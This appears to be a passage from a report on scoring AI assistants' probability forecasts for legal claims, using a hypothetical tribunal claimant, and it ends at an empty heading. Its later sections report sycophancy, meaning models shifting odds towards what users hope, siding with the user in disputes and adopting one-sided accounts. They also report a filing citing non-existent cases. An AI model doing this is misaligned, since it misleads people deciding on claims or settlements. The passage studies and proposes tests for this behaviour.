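A test for that could use Dana's question and supply the 7% drift and 15% volatility, so the correct figures are known in advance. Any good model should get the arithmetic right, so researchers would check whether it leads with the median or the mean, mentions the one-in-ten chance of ending below £10,200, and asks about fees and inflation without prompting. They could then add a sentence in which Dana says she is counting on £40,000, and see whether the headline figure moves from the median of £29,100 to the mean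 of £40,800. Both figures are correct, so a check for factual errors would miss the change.

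## Measuring the calibration of language models' forecasts

Researchers could check an assistant's answer about Dana's fund immediately, but its forecast for her tribunal claim is harder to score. The result may take years to arrive, and a fair score has to cover many finished claims and account for how confident each forecast was.

### Scoring ten claims

Suppose an assistant forecast the outcomes of ten workers' claims before their hearings. It gave five of the workers an 80% chance of winning, and three won. It gave the other five a 40% chance, and one won. Four of the ten won, so the base rate was 40%.

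The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, with a win coded as 1 and a loss as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is each forecast and y is its outcome. An 80% forecast adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, to the sum if the worker wins and 0.64 if the worker loses. The sum for the ten claims is 2.40, which gives a score of 0.24. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

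The score splits into three parts, which help to explain a poor result:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration part is the average squared gap between the forecast for each group and that group's success rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate, so it is large when the forecasts separate strong claims from weak ones. Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the claims, and it is also the score of a forecaster who gives everyone the base rate. The Brier skill score compares the assistant with that forecaster:

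Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ base-rate forecaster's score)

Two other measures are easier to read because they are in percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between forecast and success rate across groups of forecasts, weighted by group size. Signed error is the average forecast minus the overall success rate, so a positive value means the forecasts were too optimistic on average.

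| Measure | Working for the ten claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2.40 ÷ 10 | 0.24 |
| Calibration | ½ × (0.8 − 0.6)² + ½ × (0.4 − 0.2)² | 0.04 |
| Resolution | ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Brier skill score | 1 − (0.24 ÷ 0.24) | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Signed error | 0.60 − 0.40 | +0.20 |

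The skill score of 0 means the assistant did no better than if it had forecast 40% for all ten workers. It separated the stronger claims from the weaker ones, but its forecasts were too high overall, which cancelled out the benefit.

A second assistant might give the stronger five an 80% chance and tell the other five they have no chance. Its Brier score and ECE would be the same as the first assistant's, but its signed error would be zero because its overestimates for one group would cancel out its underestimates for the other. The first assistant encourages too many people to go to a hearing, while the second might persuade a worker with a winning claim to give up. Tests of assistants should therefore report the signed error as well as the ECE, particularly when many users start out hopeful.

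ECE has other weaknesses. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model can push it towards zero by giving every case the average success rate. The Brier score doesn't reward this, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. ECE also depends on how researchers group the forecasts, usually into ten bands from 0–10% to 90–100%, and small groups inflate it. If a perfectly calibrated assistant gives ten workers a 70% chance of success, their actual success rate will miss 70% by about 11 points on average, through luck.

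### Scoring award sizes

Dana also wants to know how much she would get. An assistant could answer with a range, such as an 80% chance that her award, if she wins, will be between £3,000 and £15,000. The simplest way to check such ranges is to measure their coverage, the share of actual awards that fall inside them. If only 60 of 100 awards fall inside their 80% ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

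Coverage alone rewards vagueness, since a range from £0 to £1 million would include nearly every award. Quantile loss avoids this by scoring a single point in the forecast, such as the 90th percentile, the amount that the award should exceed only one time in ten. With q as the percentile written as a fraction, the penalty is:

- q × (award − forecast), if the award is higher than the forecast
- (1 − q) × (forecast − award), if it is lower

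If the assistant puts the 90th percentile at £15,000, an award of £20,000 brings a penalty of £4,500 (0.9 × £5,000), and an award of £10,000 brings one of £500 (0.1 × £5,000). The penalty is larger for the higher award because awards above the 90th percentile should be rare. An assistant that names an absurdly high figure to avoid the 0.9 rate is still penalised at the 0.1 rate on almost every claim.

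At the 50th percentile the two penalties are equal, and forecasting the median gives the lowest total penalty. In the earlier example of five awards from £2,000 to £80,000, forecasting the median of £6,000 gives an average penalty of £8,200, while forecasting the mean of £20,000 gives £12,000. An assistant that quotes the mean when a user asks for a typical award would therefore score worse than one that quotes the median.

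### Two language models and a word counter

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) is one of the few studies that apply these measures to legal cases. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated people's rights. The models read the facts of each case and gave the probability that the court had found at least one violation. Saka chose the sample so that exactly half of the cases had a violation.

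The last column below shows how well each system ranked the cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a violation received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten tribunal claims would score 0.71.

| System | Brier score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.851 |
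| Word frequencies | Not given for this sample | Not given for this sample | 0.837 |

Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25 on this sample, so the two models had skill scores of about 0.21 and 0.17. Their forecasts were useful but missed the observed rates by 16 and 21 percentage points on average. Chance probably accounts for part of that error, since even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 with 200 cases spread evenly over ten bands.

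The word-frequency system learned only which words and two-word phrases tend to appear when the court finds a violation, using 9,000 other cases. It still ranked the cases about as well as the language models did, with differences well within the range of chance. The comparison slightly favors the word-frequency system, because the language models received no such training examples. The similar performance also suggests that the wording of the facts may reveal the outcome.

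Saka works for the company JudicialMind and so may have a commercial interest in legal AI. The main finding is unfavourable to the industry, since Saka advises buyers to be sceptical of vendors who promise superior predictions. But Saka also recommends a system that decides easy cases and refers the rest to people, which a legal AI company might well want to sell.

### A base rate from the wrong group

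The court found a violation in 89.8% of the full set of 1,000 test cases, far more than in the balanced sample. Saka also tested a more elaborate system in which the language model scored each paragraph of the facts and formulas combined the scores, starting from the 89.8% rate. This raised both models' ECE to about 0.46 and their Brier scores to about 0.45, much worse than predicting 50% every time.

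For example, in one real case, a man wanted legal recognition as a child's father, but the national courts had rejected his claim as too late. Claude gave the nine paragraphs scores from 56% to 97% and put the overall chance of a violation at 70%. The court found a violation. But one of the formulas for combining the scores treated 89.8% as neutral, so it counted a paragraph with a score of 70% as evidence against a violation, and it gave an overall chance of 12%.

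Saka's explanation is that the imported base rate pulled forecasts towards the more common outcome. In this case it did the opposite. Saka also reports that without a correction, the formula gave 96% of cases a probability of zero. The error can evidently go in either direction, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't fix it.

A single forecast can move from one base rate to another through odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

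Corrected odds = forecast odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

A 90% forecast has odds of 9 to 1. In a group where 89.8% of cases succeed, the base odds are already 8.8 to 1, so the forecast adds almost nothing to the base rate. In a group where half succeed, the base odds are 1 to 1, and correcting the forecast for this base rate gives odds of 9 ÷ 8.8, or 1.02, a probability of about 51%.

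The same correction could matter a great deal to Dana. Suppose a model learned from tribunal claims of which half succeeded, and it gives her a 70% chance. If only 30% of the people now asking would win, her corrected chance is 50%. Estimated win rates for unfair dismissal hearings range from 25% to 60%, which would put her corrected chance anywhere from 44% to 78%. The correction also assumes that the two groups differ only in their proportions of winning and losing claims. The changes to dismissal law in January 2027 could make that assumption false, because some facts may then lead to a different result.

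### When the facts give away the result

Saka's models classified finished cases, which is easier than forecasting open ones. The European Court writes its account of the facts after deciding the case, and may choose and phrase them to support its decision. *AnnoCaseLaw* (Sesodia, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) argues that these fact sections often leak the outcome. The judgments may also have been in the models' training data, as Saka acknowledges. The models may therefore be worse at forecasting open cases than these scores suggest.

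Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, also distinguished classification from forecasting, and studied applications on which the court had not yet ruled. Their models performed worse with documents from before the judgment than with summaries written afterwards. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of leakage, because the early documents may also lack facts that legitimately influenced the result.

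The closest evidence to Dana's case has the same problem. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,158 claims from published employment tribunal judgments and uses summaries of the facts from *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024). Each system read a short description of a claim and a summary of the facts, then predicted a win, a loss or some other result. The best system scored 0.62 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three results and has a maximum of 1. Law PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 with the same information.

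But people who checked the test claims found wording that hinted at the result in 26% of them, and most of the systems did better on those claims. The researchers then trained a system on only 200 three-word phrases that a language model had flagged as giveaways, such as "claimant failed to". It scored 0.56, still higher than the specialists' score.

When Watson and colleagues removed those phrases before training, the score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that the judgments still contain useful information for prediction. They may be right, but a judge's choice of facts can reveal the result even without those phrases. The list is also rough. It includes "unauthorised deduction from", which is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages. A system could use that phrase to learn that wage claims often succeed, which is legitimate evidence and available from the start.

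Of the claims in the collection with a clear result, 45% succeeded. This figure can't replace the missing win rate for unfair dismissal, because it covers all types of claim and relies mostly on a language model's reading of the judgments.

A better test would use the forms that workers and employers file at the start of a case, but researchers can rarely get them. Companies that run AI assistants may have more suitable material, since their users describe disputes before anyone has decided them. The companies would need users' permission to keep the descriptions and to ask later how the disputes ended.

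### Forecasting events that haven't happened

Tests on future events avoid most of these problems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events such as elections and sports results. Five models answered 300 questions, all of which closed after the models' training data ended. The answer was "yes" for 40% of the questions.

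Nel reported calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude beat the base rate, with a skill score of 0.057. Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse.

The worst of these figures probably reflect a misunderstanding of the instructions. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but put the chance of "yes" at 50% or more on 299 of the 300, so it was probably reporting its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If so, its confident, correct "no" answers would have been scored as confident errors.

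| Model | ECE | Times it answered "yes" | Times it put "yes" at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 109 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 96 | 257 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 72 | 180 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 81 | 222 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 69 | 299 |

If GPT-5.2's figures expressed confidence in its own answers, they averaged about 80%, and it was right 65% of the time. It was then still overconfident, but by about 15 points instead of nearly 40. The same uncertainty about what the figures measure undermines the finding that only one model beat the base rate and the evidence that reasoning harms calibration.

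Claude's answers and probabilities mostly agreed, so its results are more trustworthy. Its forecasts averaged about 44%, a signed error of about +4 points. It was less reliable when nearly certain. Of the 20 events it gave at least a 90% chance, 14 happened. A test of legal forecasts could avoid the confusion by asking for "the probability that the worker wins" and checking that the number matches the written answer.

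### How good the newest forecasters are

Newer models have replaced all five, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

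The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Most assistants do much less than this when a user asks whether they will win a case.

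Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with predictions superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

A contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this difficulty because people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is well within the range of chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the summer 2026 contest were still people.

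These results show that AI systems can forecast public events about as well as very good human forecasters, but they are weaker evidence of how well AI systems can forecast a private dispute. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's judgments. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat that price after correcting for the number of tests. Dana's claim has no market price, and much of the evidence may be in her personnel file.

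Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and says researchers still need to learn how well forecasting skill carries over to less traditional questions. Legal odds are a good example, because a capable forecaster usually starts with a base rate, and the official one for unfair dismissal is missing.

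Most legal benchmarks test whether an answer is correct, not whether the probability attached to it is accurate. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy and F1 among its measures for legal prediction, and neither distinguishes a 55% forecast from a 95% one. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) had four models predict every case argued in one Supreme Court term and found that conventional measures overstated the models' performance.

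Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for recent releases from nine model families and found no calibration results in any of them. They note that the report on GPT-4, an older model, did include such results and showed that training on human feedback had affected its calibration. A company therefore can't assume that a model that was well calibrated before this training will still be well calibrated after it.

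### A fair test of legal odds

A sound test would use claims that are still open. If the claims are old, the model may find their outcomes by searching the web, even if it hasn't already read the judgments. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) examines how searches limited to earlier dates can still return later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives similar reasons for distrusting studies that declare AI equal to superforecasters based on questions whose answers were already known.

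In their American study, Lera and colleagues met several of the conditions for a good test. They used only the record from before the outcome, counted settlements and tested on later cases. But their cases had all ended, so a language model asked to forecast them directly might have been trained on some of the results. In a test on open claims, researchers would store each forecast with its date, the model version and the exact question before anyone knew the outcome. They would also publish the scoring rules in advance, so that nobody could later choose the measure that gave the best results.

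Each forecast should cover every way a claim can end. For Dana, an assistant might give a 10% chance of winning at a hearing, 15% of losing at one, 55% of settling and 20% of the claim ending in some other way. The total chance of a hearing is 25%, so these figures imply a 40% chance of winning if there is one. The Brier score for several outcomes adds the squared error for each outcome and runs from 0 to 2. If Dana settles, this forecast scores 0.10² + 0.15² + 0.45² + 0.20², or 0.275.

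Settlements are harder to record because many are confidential. Researchers could ask whether a worker received more than a preset amount instead of asking for the exact sum, but some agreements may forbid disclosing even that. Researchers would also have to follow up with people who dropped their claims, because otherwise the results would come mostly from users with good outcomes.

Researchers should report results separately for each type of claim. An assistant that overestimates the chance of winning by 10 percentage points for dismissal claims and underestimates it by 10 points for an equal number of wage claims has an overall signed error of zero, yet it misleads both groups of claimants. Researchers should also compare the assistant's forecasts with the base rate for that type of claim and with the forecasts of a lawyer who reads the same description.

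The hardest requirement to meet is having enough cases. If an assistant correctly gives each of 100 workers a 70% chance of winning, the standard error of their success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Even with a perfectly calibrated assistant, the number who win would therefore fall between about 61 and 79 in 95% of such tests. Narrowing that margin to three points either way would take about 900 forecasts of 70%.

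Only about six in every 100 workers who notify Acas reach a hearing, so a study would need to start with about 1,700 workers to observe 100 hearings, and some workers would wait years. Researchers could check forecasts of settlement sooner. But the claims that end first aren't typical, so researchers should follow everyone who asked for a forecast in a given period and report how many claims remain open.

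Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. A worker who is told she has a 20% chance of winning her claim may accept a settlement offer, which leaves no ruling to compare with the forecast. Researchers could record forecasts without showing them to anyone, but it would be hard to justify hiding useful information from people with deadlines. Showing the forecasts to a random half of participants would be fairer if the other half received the usual advice, and it would also show whether the odds helped people make better decisions.

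### Correcting forecasts after the event

A company could use a record like this to correct later forecasts, which is called recalibration. In the example of ten claims, the assistant was 20 percentage points too optimistic about both groups. Multiplying the odds by ⅜ turns its 80% forecasts into 60% and its 40% forecasts into 20%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20 and raises the skill score from 0 to 0.17.

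That improvement looks larger than it should because the correction was chosen using the same ten claims it was scored on. A fair test would use one set of claims to choose the correction and another to score it. Saka reports that a simple recalibration removed nearly all of one system's calibration error, but the graph illustrating this used the same cases for both steps.

The type of correction matters too. Nel recommends temperature scaling, a common method that divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a 90% forecast becomes 75% and a 10% forecast becomes 25%. This helps when forecasts are too extreme in both directions, but it can make overly optimistic forecasts worse. It would move the assistant's 40% forecasts towards 50%, although only 20% of those workers won.

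Recalibration can't separate a strong claim from a weak one if both received the same forecast. It may also stop working when the law changes or the company updates its model. A company that replaces its model every few months might never have enough finished claims to correct the current one.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that used statistical calibration to correct for language models' biases and matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from active prediction markets, the system did worse than the market consensus, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better forecasts than the consensus alone.

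### When an assistant should decline to answer

An assistant can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Saka tested a method that uses errors on past cases to decide which new cases are safe to answer and which need a person, with the aim of being right at least 95% of the time. The system answered 14% of the cases and was right on 96.8% of those. A simpler version answered 29% and was right on 85.9%. This test covered all 1,000 cases and used the word-frequency scores, because the language models had scored only the smaller sample.

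The gain is smaller than it looks, because always answering "violation" would have been right 89.8% of the time. The safeguard was also weakest for the rarer result, cases without a violation. When Saka repeated the test on different divisions of the cases, the system broke its error limit for this group 46% of the time, because it had too few of them to learn from. Tribunal data could have the same problem with unusual claims, which are often the reason people ask for help.

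Saka also argues that a system should refer a case to a person if the system's chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a solicitor's review costs £300 and a wrong answer costs £3,000, the limit is 10%, so the system should answer alone only when its forecast is above 90% or below 10%.

This works when a system has to say "win" or "lose" and a person can review the remaining cases. Dana may have nobody to refer her claim to. She also doesn't need a prediction of "win" or "lose", because she is deciding whether to accept an offer, and a forecast near 50% can be very useful for that. An assistant should decline to give her a number if it has little evidence about claims like hers. If it has data on hundreds of similar claims and half succeeded, it should tell her 50%.

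## What assistants tell users who hope to win

A 50% forecast is useful to Dana only if she would have got the same figure without mentioning how badly she needs to win. Several British employment lawyers say that assistants flatter workers into expecting too much, though the lawyers offer little evidence of what the assistants wrote.

### Complaints from lawyers

Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports the law firm's survey of 200 human resources professionals. Sixty per cent suspected that an employee had used AI in at least one grievance, the formal complaint a worker makes to an employer. One in three had dealt with a tribunal claim or other legal action that they believed the employee had used AI to prepare. Fifty-two per cent said AI-drafted grievances were harder to resolve, because the language was too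 legalistic or lacked personal context.

The headline's claim about "unrealistic hopes" comes from Elaine Huttley, a partner at the firm, who says AI tools often exaggerate how far an employer has breached a worker's rights and how much compensation the worker might get. None of these figures measures anyone's hopes. The managers were also guessing who had used AI, and a union official or a relative with legal training may have written some of the long, formal letters.

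Gordon (2026) argues in *Strategies for managing the use of AI in employee disputes* that workers are less likely to consider a reasonable offer once an AI tool has put a value on their claim. Penningtons Manches Cooper makes the same complaint in *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* and describes a case in which the firm acted against a worker who had no lawyer. One of his documents cited 46 earlier cases, nine of which did not exist, and misrepresented the other 37. The tribunal ordered him to pay several thousand pounds in costs. The case shows serious errors in AI-written legal research, but it does not show what an assistant told him about his chances.

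All three accounts come from firms advising employers, and an offer that seems reasonable to an employer's lawyer may seem low to the worker's. Gordon says that employers may need bigger settlement budgets to deal with inflated expectations, so some workers may have gained from their high expectations.

Karen Jackson, whose firm represents employees, agrees with much of this. In didlaw's *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case* (2026), she writes that AI doesn't give an accurate view of a claim's prospects or value. Some people who contact the firm believe they can claim because their employer didn't answer a request for their personal data, but a tribunal can't rule on that. Jackson competes with chatbots for clients, but she has no reason to want low settlements.

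But lawyers on both sides see a skewed sample. If an assistant told 1,000 workers that their claims were weak and 900 of them gave up, the lawyers would meet only the 100 who went ahead, and might conclude that assistants encourage everyone.

### What the judges noticed

In October 2025, Barry Clarke, president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, said judges were seeing more use of AI by people without lawyers (Employment Tribunals (England & Wales), *Minutes of the National User Group meeting*, 2025). He said one possible consequence was an increase in "inflated schedules of loss". A schedule of loss is the document in which a claimant sets out how much money they want. Minutes of a meeting six days earlier, from Employment Tribunals (Scotland) (2026), mention only that people were using AI to draft claims.

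By March 2026 the judges sounded more certain. Irish Legal News' *Britain* quotes minutes recording their "shared view" that AI was likely behind inflated schedules, more complex claims and more applications for interim relief. Interim relief is an order that makes an employer take a worker back or pay wages before the case is decided. Applications for it had risen from about 20 a year to about 20 a month at most offices. If the first figure is a national total and each of the ten regions in England and Wales now receives 20 a month, applications have risen 120-fold, to 2,400 a year.

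The surge in applications for interim relief is the best of the indirect evidence, because a worker who wants interim relief must show that their claim is nearly certain to succeed. Either many applicants believe their claims are that strong, or nobody has explained the test to them. But an assistant could have caused the surge without giving anyone inflated odds, by mentioning interim relief and offering to draft the application. A schedule of loss can also grow without inflated odds if the assistant lists every kind of compensation a tribunal could award.

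EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that Clarke called the judges' view of AI's effect anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the rise in claims. This seems to conflict with didlaw's summary, according to which the minutes of the same meeting attribute a 39% rise to AI. The official statistics don't record whether claimants used AI. In October 2025 the government was about to repeat its survey of tribunal applicants, last carried out in 2018. The government could usefully ask applicants how much they expected to win and where that figure came from.

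### One question to ChatGPT

Jackson also describes a small test in didlaw's *ChatGPT says I can get aggravated damages* (2025). She asked ChatGPT whether she could get aggravated damages, which are extra compensation for high-handed, insulting or oppressive conduct, in an employment tribunal. ChatGPT first replied that they are rare and available only in very limited circumstances, an answer she considered correct.

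ChatGPT ended its reply by offering to show her how to frame such a claim so that the tribunal would be "more likely to take it seriously". Jackson rightly thought this could be valuable to people without lawyers, but ChatGPT made the offer before it had any information about the employer's conduct. She also points out that people who have suffered discrimination tend to think their employer's behaviour fits the description. A worker who accepts the offer may end up with a persuasive draft and forget that the remedy is rare.

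One exchange can't show what assistants usually do. Jackson asked a neutral question and gave no facts, but a worker might type three angry paragraphs and then ask, "This is aggravated damages, isn't it?"

### How hope could change a forecast

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user appears to want or believe. In legal advice, it can start with a client's one-sided account. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several turns, compares a model's advice with both the court record and the client's story. It reports that models can adopt the client's unverified version of events and then use legal knowledge to support it. This sycophancy may look more professional than simple flattery, which makes it harder for a client to notice.

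Training can make this worse. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheatBench* that this can reward agreement at the expense of truth. Users seem to like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered personal conflicts with the help of either a sycophantic model or a more balanced one. The sycophantic model made them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in a study of hypothetical chats and 10% in a study of live ones, but they trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again.

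The sycophantic model was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In a dismissal claim, that would mean leaving out the employer's defence, which would make Dana's chances look better even if every sentence about her own case was accurate.

Long conversations give a user more chances to push back. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions they had shown they could answer. The models changed more answers after several rounds of wrong opinions from the user than after one. Pushback with no content, similar to "are you sure?", changed 38.6% of one model's answers, 10.7% of another's and 0.8% of the third's. A company can't assume that its assistant will respond to pushback the way another company's does.

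A user may also paste in a misleading article or a wrong account of a case. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that as researchers added more misleading material that looked authoritative, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 14.8% on legal questions and from 65.2% to 50.5% on medical questions.

Studies of financial tasks are more reassuring. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found that models' performance dropped only slightly or modestly when users disputed a correct answer. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) concludes that models also resist pressure from motivated investors better than people do.

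These results may not carry over to odds, because models are less likely to give in to users when a question has a definite answer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) presented one model with opposite opinions. On seven topics, including whether tea is better than coffee, the model agreed with whichever opinion the user expressed 93.2% of the time on average. It accepted false statements about hard facts less than 6% of the time. Dana's chance of winning falls somewhere between an opinion and a hard fact, and an assistant could raise its estimate from 45% to 55% without contradicting any known fact.

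### Two sides of the same dispute

The clearest evidence about disputes comes from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026). The researchers wrote 60 disputes, over matters such as workplace conflicts, loans and overhanging trees, and told each one from both parties' points of view. The model always saw both accounts in full, but the researchers varied which party was "me" and which was "them", as well as which account came first. The model had to choose a side in one word.

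In tests, GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both favoured the user on average, and Qwen did so in all 60 disputes. Changing which party was the user moved GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.34 on a logarithmic scale of odds. In an evenly balanced dispute, a shift that large would mean a 99% chance of siding with the user. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent, though, and leaned against the user in a minority of disputes.

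These percentages measure how often the model chose a word, not the chance of winning it would estimate for someone's case. Both models are also far less advanced than today's. But the text was identical, so a better account from the user can't explain the results.

When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user instead. In an evenly balanced dispute, it would have only about a 5% chance of siding with the user. A worker who types "be brutally honest" may therefore get a gloomier answer that is no more accurate.

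Hiding the user's identity worked better. The researchers renamed the parties, for example as "Person D" and "Person Q", and gave each model the answer reached by a copy of itself that did not know which party was the user. Qwen followed that answer 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%, which greatly reduced the bias. But both models followed it more often when it favoured the user, so a company using this method would do better to show the user the copy's forecast directly.

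Renaming the parties is less useful if Dana is the only one who has described the dispute. Her account would probably reveal whose side it came from, and it would still leave out whatever she didn't know.

### When the user has money at stake

No published study appears to test whether a user's hopes change the odds an assistant gives for that user's own legal claim. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) examines whether gender, rather than hope, biases models' assessments of the outcome of a Czech parenting case.

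The closest test for financial odds is in *CheatBench*. Phan and colleagues asked models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. In other versions of the prompt, the user was thinking of investing in a named AI company and would lose out if the bubble burst. They also asked for seven forecasts about science and technology, such as the chance of a crewed Mars landing by 2040. They asked for each forecast alone, with a comment from a user in the field who expected the event to happen, and with a comment from a user who doubted it. Each model answered every prompt 100 times.

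The score is the average shift towards the outcome the user hopes for, as a percentage of the largest possible shift. If a model lowers its estimate of a crash from 40% to 36% for an investor, it has moved a tenth of the way to zero and scores 10. Nine recent models scored between 9 and 35, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the lowest. If the same shifts applied to Dana's claim, a true 40% chance of winning would become about 45% with the lowest score and 61% with the highest. With the mean award of £13,749, the larger shift would raise her estimate of the claim's value before costs by about £2,900.

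The real effect could easily be smaller. Phan and colleagues chose the seven forecasts because models' answers to them had moved in both directions in earlier tests. The users also said they worked in the field, and a forecaster might reasonably give an expert's opinion some weight. In an earlier check of the investment question, models also lowered their estimate of a crash for users who would profit from one, so some of the shift must have a cause other than models telling users what they hope to hear.

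Several models moved further towards doubtful users than towards hopeful ones. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved only 1–7% of the way towards a user who believed in a forecast, but 22–34% of the way towards one who doubted it. If legal odds work the same way, the user most at risk may be the worker who writes "I probably don't have a case, do I?" and then drops a good claim without a lawyer or judge ever hearing about it.

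### A paired test for legal odds

Researchers could adapt these methods to a claim like Dana's. They would write one set of facts that included both sides' accounts and present it to the assistant three times, with the user as Dana, as her employer and as a neutral observer. They would ask for the user's chance of winning in the first two cases and Dana's chance in the third. "Winning" has to mean getting a favorable tribunal ruling on whether the dismissal was unfair, because both sides might count a settlement as a win.

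Suppose the assistant tells Dana she has a 70% chance of winning and tells her employer it has a 65% chance. Only one of them can win, so the two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 135%. If the assistant tells a neutral observer that Dana has a 40% chance, which leaves her employer with 60%, then it has added 30 percentage points for Dana and 5 for her employer.

An excess that large could cause an unnecessary hearing. In Priest and Klein's model, with £20,000 at stake and £3,000 of extra costs for each side, the case goes to a hearing if the two sides' estimates of Dana's chances are more than 30 points apart. Here they are 35 points apart, because her employer puts her chances at only 35%. No offer could satisfy both sides, but if they agreed that her chances were 40%, any sum between £5,000 and £11,000 would. Lawyers' complaints about AI concern workers' expectations, but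 an employer who consults an assistant could be just as overconfident, and the paired test would detect it.

The researchers could then change one thing at a time.

| Version | What changes | What a sound assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hope | Dana says she is counting on the money | Gives the same odds and leads with the same figure |
| Stated doubt | Dana says she probably has no case | Gives the same odds |
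| Empty pushback | Dana replies that the estimate is too negative | Keeps the estimate and explains it |
| New evidence | Dana produces an email in which her manager admits inventing the warnings | Raises the estimate |
| Missing facts | Dana leaves out three earlier warnings | Asks why her employer dismissed her and gives a wider range |

The version with new evidence is needed because an assistant could otherwise pass the pushback test by never changing its estimate. In the version with missing facts, a higher estimate isn't necessarily a fault, since Dana hasn't mentioned the warnings. The researchers should see whether the assistant asks about missing facts, then reveal the warnings and check that its estimate falls to the level it gave when it had all the facts. If the estimate stays higher, the assistant is still giving too much weight to Dana's first account.

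They should also record which true figure comes first, as in the proposed test on Dana's savings. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes excessive agreement from excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. Mirroring may affect only how an answer presents information. An assistant could accurately tell a hopeful Dana that two in three lodged claims end in a settlement or a win, and a doubtful Dana that only six in 100 disputes reach a hearing.

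One pair of answers proves little, because a model can give different numbers to the same question. If its estimates typically vary by 10 points, the average of 100 answers will usually fall within about two points of its long-run average. The role test would also need dozens of disputes, including some that the employer should clearly win. Even then, it would measure only consistency. An assistant that told everyone 50% would pass, so researchers would still have to compare its forecasts with real outcomes to measure accuracy.

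### The Nippon Life allegations

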